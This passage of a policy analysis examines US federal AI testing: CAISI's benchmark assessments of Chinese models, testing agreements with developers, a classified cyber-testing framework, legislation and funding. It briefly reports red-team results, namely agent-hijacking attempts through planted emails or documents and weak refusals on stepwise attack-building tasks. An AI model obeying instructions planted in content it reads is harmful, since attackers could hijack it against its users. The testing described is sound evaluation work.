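CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, which is good practice because it couldn't drop the ones that favored DeepSeek. But the eight-month lag it reported still depends on which benchmarks it chose. It gave the five fields equal weight, though in mathematics alone DeepSeek showed no lag behind Opus 4.6. It also reported a margin of error for each ability estimate but not for the lag.

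The center's mandate includes assessing adversaries' AI, so readers may reasonably wonder whether it seeks out unfavorable results about Chinese models. Its 2026 report is some evidence that it also publishes results that favor a Chinese company when it finds them. An earlier report, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, found that DeepSeek's models lagged on both performance and cost. The 2026 report was more favorable. On tasks that both models solved, DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with results ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

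### GLM-5.2 and its error bars

The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026. CAISI finished its assessment of the model on July 8 and published it nine days later (CAISI, 2026). This process is much faster than an uplift trial. The full report, *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (CAISI, 2026), gives a standard error for nearly every score.

| Benchmark | Tasks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
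|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 41 | 21.4 ± 0.9 | 38.1 ± 1.1 | 40.7 ± 1.1 | 57.2 ± 1.1 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | 285 | 39.3 ± 2.9 | 48.4 ± 3.0 | 70.5 ± 2.7 | 65.6 ± 2.8 |
| PortBench | Not stated | 41.7 ± 4.5 | 60.7 ± 4.0 | 78.0 ± 2.6 | 80.1 ± 2.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 489 | 75.3 ± 2.0 | 87.1 ± 1.5 | 81.0 ± 1.8 | 89.6 ± 1.4 |
| FrontierScience | Not stated | 74.5 ± 3.1 | 79.5 ± 2.9 | 79.0 ± 2.9 | 83.0 ± 2.7 |
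| GPQA-Diamond | 198 | 91.4 ± 2.0 | 90.9 ± 2.0 | 95.5 ± 1.5 | 92.9 ± 1.8 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | 30 | 98.6 ± 0.8 | 97.1 ± 1.2 | 100.0 ± 0.0 | 99.5 ± 0.5 |
| PUMaC 2024 | 55 | 95.5 ± 1.4 | 97.3 ± 1.1 | 96.4 ± 1.3 | 97.7 ± 1.0 |
| SMT 2025 | 58 | 97.8 ± 1.0 | 95.7 ± 1.3 | 98.7 ± 0.7 | 95.0 ± 3.5 |

CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. Overall, it performed about as well as GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and on cyber tasks about as well as Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. Z.ai had placed the model's coding ability between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly worse than even Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

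With errors of this size, GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 are indistinguishable on GPQA-Diamond, and Opus's 9-point lead on CTF-Archive-Diamond is only just large enough to tell them apart.

Some of the standard errors look too small. GPT-5.5 solved all the OTIS-AIME problems and got a standard error of zero, a fault that Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova warn about. A model that can't solve 5% of such problems would still have about a one-in-five chance of solving every problem in a set of 30. ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack, has a seventh as many tasks as CTF-Archive-Diamond but a third of the standard error. Each of its 41 tasks has up to 16 milestones, and the calculation may treat related milestones as independent, or it may cover only the variation between runs on the same tasks.

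The mathematics scores also depend on the prompt. CAISI used one that Z.ai recommends and found that scores were 5–10% lower without it. That drop is at least as large as any difference between the four models on those tests, so we can't tell from them which model is best at mathematics.

The report also covers security and safeguards. CAISI tried 31 public attacks to see whether an attacker could hijack an agent through a planted email or document. It picked the best attack for each model on one set of cases and measured that attack's success on another. None of these attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. The model also resisted automated attacks better than other open-weight models, though not as well as American closed ones.

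GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 plainly malicious cyber requests, but it never refused during ten tasks that involved building attacks step by step with no openly malicious purpose. An evaluator who used only the first test would have greatly overestimated its safeguards. Anyone who downloads the model can also remove its safeguards, so it is easier to misuse than either result suggests.

### When other testers get different results

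Outsiders seem to have published little direct criticism of the two reports, and the main challenge to them comes from other tests. Two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, found that GLM-5.2 matched leading American models at investigating attacks and finding vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). CAISI's cyber tests mainly measured a different skill, exploiting weaknesses, so both sets of results could be correct. A company that wants AI to defend its network may care more about the private results.

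A study from Britain's AI Security Institute provides better support for CAISI's conclusion. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro perform like closed models released four to seven months earlier. CAISI's four-month estimate for GLM-5.2 in cyber is at the low end of that range. Its eight-month estimate for DeepSeek covers all five fields, so it isn't directly comparable.

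The two institutes then jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. CAISI had tested an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, in November 2025. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on July 23, a week after the model's release and before its weights were due to be released. Early results like these give companies some time to prepare before anyone can run a model without restrictions.

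Because they worked so quickly, the institutes estimated Kimi K3's overall cyber ability from ExploitBench alone, which they said made the margin of error wider than for other models. They also tested it on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models, and it completed the attack in one of ten attempts. With so few attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 40%. The institutes warned that the network had no active defenders and contained a deliberate path for the attacker.

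Even a government tester can get slightly different results from the same model on the same tasks within a month. The joint report gave GLM-5.2 a score of 24% on the same 41 ExploitBench tasks for which CAISSI's own report had given 21.4%. If the two results have similar standard errors, a gap of that size is near the limit of what chance would explain. The institutes may have changed the setup.

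### Agreements with developers

CAISI can test an open-weight model without anyone's permission. For closed models, it relies on voluntary agreements with developers. It announced the first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. It has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. It added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on May 5, 2026.

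The agreements let the government test models before and after release and do joint research with the developers. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that the center had completed more than 40 such evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. Specialists from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. NIST describes the center's job as leading unclassified evaluations, so other agencies presumably lead the classified ones.

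Developers often give CAISI versions of their models that have weaker safeguards or none. This matters because a model may be able to help with a cyberattack even if it refuses to. In the GLM-5.2 report, for example, CAISI measured the abilities of Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview with their outer safeguards switched off. It tested refusals on versions of Opus and GPT-5.5 with the public safeguards on. An evaluator with only a public account couldn't have told whether a model was unable to do a task or refusing to do it.

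Developers get early warning of problems and learn how the government tests. NIST expects this to encourage them to improve their products voluntarily, but it hasn't published a list of such improvements. Most of CAISI's detailed public reports are about Chinese models that anyone could have tested, so outsiders know least about the tests for which its access is most valuable. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House has also finalized a voluntary framework for testing advanced models' hacking abilities.

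### What an audit law changes

A developer can't opt out of a law that applies to it, as it can with a voluntary agreement. Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028.

Such a law creates demand for evaluation methods without supplying them. Developers will need auditors every year, which gives audit firms a reason to hire specialists and develop procedures. Auditors will want procedures they can defend if a regulator or court questions their work, and a published NIST method would probably be easier to defend than one they made up themselves. NIST's voluntary guidance could therefore become normal practice in Illinois without the state requiring it.

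NIST's planned testing standard is unlikely to be ready by 2028, so the first auditors will have to choose their criteria without it, and firms that have built a business around one set of criteria may resist changing them. The law also creates demand for audits without creating demand for quality, and a firm that won a contract by offering a low price has little reason to pay for repeated trials or a proper uplift study.

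### What counts as adoption?

Citations, such as the one from CSIS, are the easiest kind of adoption to count, but a company may follow a method without citing it. Similar work may also have nothing to do with NIST. For example, *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used item response theory to study biology benchmarks and found that many of the tasks were no longer informative. CAISI uses the same family of methods, but these methods are decades old, so the resemblance isn't evidence that either borrowed from the other.

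Contracts are stronger evidence because they commit the parties to doing something. But the CRADAs with Scale and OpenMined, the agreement with GSA and the agreements with five developers mostly commit the parties to working together. The number of agreements or completed evaluations measures CAISI's activity, but not how many organizations now test AI differently.

The best evidence would be a decision that someone made differently because of a test. For example, a developer might delay a release, GSA might keep a model off USAi, or a company might decide not to give an agent access to its email. The more than 40 evaluations have probably led to some decisions like these, since they would take a lot of work to run without any effect. But none of the published material on these agreements identifies one, and confidentiality would often prevent the people involved from disclosing it.

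GSA could collect this evidence with little effort. It would record whether it planned to offer a model on USAi, and with what restrictions, before seeing CAISI's results, then record its decision again afterwards. If GSA changed its decision on three of 20 models, for example, it could publish those numbers without naming the models. If GSA never changed a decision, CAISI would have reason to investigate whether its results were arriving too late or adding nothing to what GSA already knew.

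## Is the federal work open, authorised and funded enough?

Much of what CAISI's tests accomplish is confidential. Since June 2026, so is a separate federal process for testing the most advanced models. NIST has only a small part in that process.

### The June order and the unpublished framework

President Trump set up this process on June 2 with Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials.

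The other was to design a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask whether its model is covered and, if it is, give the government up to 30 days of access before releasing the model to other "trusted partners". It can also work with officials to choose those partners. The order does not authorize mandatory licensing. It requires the three agencies only to consult NIST, through the Commerce Secretary. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, the May draft had left out the Secretary and allowed up to 90 days of access.

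On August 3 the White House announced that its voluntary AI testing framework was final, but it did not disclose the document, the testing metrics or the start date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The text was still secret on September 10, according to CBS News (2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on September 1. The group argues that the public should know how the government reviews such models, which companies take part and what law allows the reviews, as Allen (2026) explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. The government soon released 132 pages, but Marcus (2026) writes in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that they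 revealed the framework only "very partly".

On October 30 the government refused, by letter, to release the rest. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarizes the letter and its index of 30 records. One is the seven-page framework, another is a draft executive order that the government cites as the record on its legal authority, and the other 28 identify trusted partners. The government argues that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security", and cites commercial confidentiality and the privacy of presidential deliberations. No court appears to have ruled on these arguments.

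CAISSI has become less open too. A June article by Hsiao (2026), *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, relayed a report that officials had told the center to stop publishing on leading models' capabilities. If so, the order didn't take full effect at once, because the center published its assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in July. By August members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. NIST has kept publishing guidance, including the November draft on uplift.

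### What could the government safely publish?

Keeping test questions secret is compatible with good science, as long as outsiders can examine the method. For example, NIST publishes the scoring rule for AITE's public safety test, so anyone can see that it weights false alarms oddly, but people outside the government can't check the NSA's process for a similar mistake.

A threshold makes such mistakes more serious. Suppose the NSA used 41 independent tasks, as many as ExploitBench has, and covered any model that solved at least 60% of them. A model with a 55% chance of solving each task would cross the threshold about one time in four, and one with a 65% chance would fall short about as often. The NSA may well use more tasks or allow for chance in some other way, but developers' customers and independent researchers can't tell.

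The government has good security reasons to keep some things secret. Publishing attack tasks could help criminals practice, publishing a precise threshold would let a developer aim just below it, and publishing a list of organizations with early access would show foreign spies where to look for the model. Companies may also share less if they expect their secrets to become public. These reasons don't apply equally to everything the government is withholding.

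| Material | Main risk of publishing it | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| The framework's terms | Probably small, since participating companies presumably know them | What developers agree to, and who decides |
| The method: skills tested, number of tasks, attempts, grading and margins of error | Some hints about what officials look for | Whether the test supports the conclusions |
| Scores for each model | Attackers learn which model is most useful to them | Whether independent tests agree |
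| The tasks | Contamination, and help for attackers | Whether individual tasks have errors |

The government could publish the first two, delay the scores until developers have strengthened their safeguards, and let outside experts with security clearances check the tasks. Scale has already released part of a test in this way, with DualChem.

The case for withholding the whole framework looks weakest. The seven-page document may include a sensitive threshold, but the government could ordinarily black that out. The government says in its letter that it can't reasonably separate any part for release, which is hard to assess without seeing the document.

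### Which tasks have a basis in law?

Congress has instructed NIST by law to work on AI risk, standards and testbeds. A new president can change how NIST does this work but can't cancel those instructions without Congress.

CAISI appears to have no founding statute. Its mandate comes from the Commerce Secretary, and its assignments under the Action Plan come from the White House. It uses some powers Congress has granted, such as NIST's authority to sign joint research agreements. Congress has also recognized the center by allocating money to it. For fiscal year 2026, that allocation is in a statement accompanying the spending law, which gives the statement its usual effect on how agencies divide their funds (Bill Sponsor, 2026). The allocation supports the center for a year but doesn't establish it permanently or define its job.

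The June process also rests on an executive order. The order makes participation voluntary, so Allen goes too far in saying that the executive branch already chooses which companies can release their products. But developers may doubt that they can safely refuse. In the same month, the administration used a temporary export control to limit foreign access to Anthropic's Mythos/Fable system, according to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026).

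Two Senate bills would put more of the work into law. Senator Todd Young and three colleagues from both parties introduced the larger one, the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), on February 26. It would require NIST to establish the center within 90 days, under its former name, to help companies and agencies develop voluntary ways of assessing AI. The center's 17 listed functions include testing whether existing metrics work, supporting red teaming and producing resources for agencies that evaluate AI themselves. NIST would also have to create a consortium and consult it every quarter, but it would get no new enforcement power.

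The bill's confidentiality rule would let a company decide which of the material it supplied was confidential, and only that company and the center could see the confidential material. Read literally, this would shut out the weapons chemists and virologists from other agencies who now help the center interpret dangerous answers. NIST could still publish aggregated information with identifying details removed. The section on the center doesn't require it to publish its results on individual models.

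The narrower TEST AI Act would, according to Congress.wiki (2025), create a pilot program in which NIST and the Department of Energy build testbeds for AI, especially systems that federal agencies use, and measure qualities such as reliability, privacy, security and bias. The two agencies would have 180 days to sign an agreement and two years to set up the testbeds. A working group from government, universities and industry would help decide what to measure, and the strategy would be public.

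Senator Ben Ray Luján introduced that bill on May 7, 2025. The Senate referred both bills to its Commerce Committee, and neither appears to have become law. Either bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before its term ends in early January 2027.

### How much money is there?

Congress gave NIST $1.85 billion for fiscal year 2026, including $55 million for AI research and measurement. Of that, CAISI's share was $10 million, according to *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), in which members of the House asked for full funding the following year. The center receives about half a percent of NIST's budget.

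NIST's total also makes its laboratories look better funded than they are. Federal Budget IQ reports that Congress raised NIST's research account by $392 million in 2026. But budget slides from NIST (2026) show that $405.3 million of that account is for outside bodies and projects that members of Congress chose. Funding for NIST's own laboratory programs fell by $13.3 million.

The table compares those programs with the group of science agencies that includes NSF and NASA. The laboratory figures come from NIST's March slides and a later set from NIST (2026), except for the 2026 request, which is derived from Federal Budget IQ's comparison. The science figures come from the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2026 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* and its overview for fiscal year 2027.

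| Fiscal year | NIST laboratory programs | NSF, NASA and related science offices |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, enacted | $857.2 million | $33.9 billion |
| 2026, requested | About $757 million | $22.7 billion |
| 2026, enacted | $843.9 million | $33.2 billion |
| 2027, requested | $729.2 million | $22.8 billion |

NSF's budget was about $9.1 billion in 2025. The administration requested $3.9 billion for 2026, and Congress provided $8.75 billion. The 2027 request for the whole group is almost the same as the 2026 one, so it probably includes another deep cut to NSF. Congress largely rejected the 2026 request, but a university deciding whether to hire evaluation researchers can't count on it doing so again.

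The administration wants to cut NIST's laboratory programs by 14% in 2027 while adding $17 million for AI, partly to expand CAISI. The center would get a large increase, but the cuts could still weaken evaluation if they fell on the statisticians and measurement specialists whose work it uses. House appropriators proposed $725.4 million for the laboratories, slightly less than the administration did.

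Fiscal year 2027 began in October without a final budget. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its proposals on November 12. Its $81.1 billion bill for commerce, justice and science is almost $4 billion larger than the House version. Temporary funding runs out on December 11, according to Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. Such funding usually continues the previous year's programs without paying for new ones, so CAISSI may have to wait for any expansion.

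CAISI counts 17 Action Plan assignments, so a $10 million budget would provide less than $600,000 for each. The same amount would fund fewer than seven AI Forge projects at that program's first-round limit of $1.5 million each. If each employee cost $250,000 a year including overhead, the budget would cover 40 people and leave nothing for computing or uplift trials.

The Associated Press puts CAISSI's budget at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, which implies about $80 million for Britain. That comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because CAISSI can draw on the rest of NIST, specialists at other agencies and free access to developers' models. But its budget still looks too small to cover regular tests of leading models, studies of foreign ones, guidance for agencies and trials with people. The $55 million for all of NIST's AI work is easier to defend, though ITL's plan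 for hundreds of hidden tests would probably need more.

### Who does the center answer to?

CAISSI's leadership has been unstable. Officials hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days, the Associated Press reports. His replacement resigned after a few months, and NIST's head now also serves as acting director. In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cites The Information. The three officials would report to the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to co-manage the center six months earlier.

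Critics worry that the White House could alter or suppress findings to help the AI industry. Caroline Siegel Singh, who co-wrote the proposal for a federal audit clearinghouse, told the Associated Press that nonpartisan or bipartisan experts should do this work. Others think closer ties to the president could bring the center more attention and money. Both views could be right, because an office can gain influence over decisions while losing its freedom to publish.

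No public evidence shows that anyone has changed a result, and it is somewhat reassuring that the center published findings that favored DeepSeek. The halt in publication is more worrying, because it could keep a finding that an official dislikes from the public without anyone changing it. The center's choice of tests is also affected by the shift from one administration's interest in harm to the next one's interest in foreign competition. Accurate results could still give a misleading picture if politicians chose what the center tested.

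The center also depends on the companies it tests. The Associated Press contrasts AI testing with car safety, where government researchers crash the cars, publish the data and set national standards. A government can buy a car without the manufacturer's help, but it needs the developer's cooperation to test a closed model properly. A company that dislikes the center's conclusions could decline to provide its next model or demand narrower terms.

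The best defense of this arrangement is that it gets CAISI access that outsiders lack. Developers have given the center unreleased models and versions with weaker safeguards, which they would not give to a hostile inspector without legal powers. OpenAI has also urged policymakers to increase the center's funding and support. That could mean developers find its tests useful, or that they prefer a voluntary federal tester to a regulator.

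Some measures to protect the center's independence would cost little. Before a test, the center could agree with the developer on what it will publish, then release at least a short summary whatever the result. It could announce each year which kinds of model it will test, including American ones, so that readers would notice if a report was not published. Congress could give the director a fixed term. The Innovation Act's section on the center includes none of these measures, so the bill would make CAISSI more permanent but not much more independent.

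### Two assessments of the Action Plan

The Wilson Center, a Washington think tank, checked the public record for each of the plan's 103 recommendations as of August 27, 2026. It found a completed public output for seven, partial implementation of 54 and work in progress on nine. It could not verify the other 33, some of which may involve work that isn't public. By this count, the administration had at least partly implemented 59% of the recommendations, including the 7% it had completed.

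This method requires strict evidence, but it can count a recommendation as complete once an agency has published the right document or opened the right program, regardless of the results. The audit credits NSF with funding AI-ready test beds in several fields, although the grants pay only for planning them. The Wilson Center recognizes the general problem and wants next year's review to look for practical results.

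The audit rates model evaluation fairly well because the center has published reports on Chinese models. But the auditors found no public record of how agencies use such findings. They suggest this may be because the industry is confused about which benchmarks are relevant. Secrecy and a failure to keep records are each at least as likely. The audit cites the Government Accountability Office, which found that four agencies, including GSA, weren't systematically collecting lessons from their AI purchases.

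In *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), a letter to a House subcommittee, Ryan Nabil asks whether the plan's programs can last. Nabil is director of technology policy at the National Taxpayers Union Foundation, which campaigns for limited government. Nabil argues from the design of the institutions and does not measure what they have done. Evaluations and shared research facilities depend heavily on coordination by the White House science office, which has a limited budget, no regulatory authority of its own and leaders who change with the president. Nabil wants Congress to renew the 2020 AI initiative act, define the purpose of federal evaluations and separate research and assessment from enforcement.

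The letter also warns that federal evaluation is "expanding faster than its governance framework". It gives no figures for this, and CAISI's $10 million budget doesn't suggest rapid growth. It also refers to experience in other regulated fields without naming any cases. But the argument has become stronger since Nabil wrote in January, because the June order gave a classified test a role in how developers release their models. The letter calls for basic transparency and a way to correct mistakes, but the order creates no right that a developer could enforce in court, and the government has published no procedure for challenging the NSA's decision that a model is covered.
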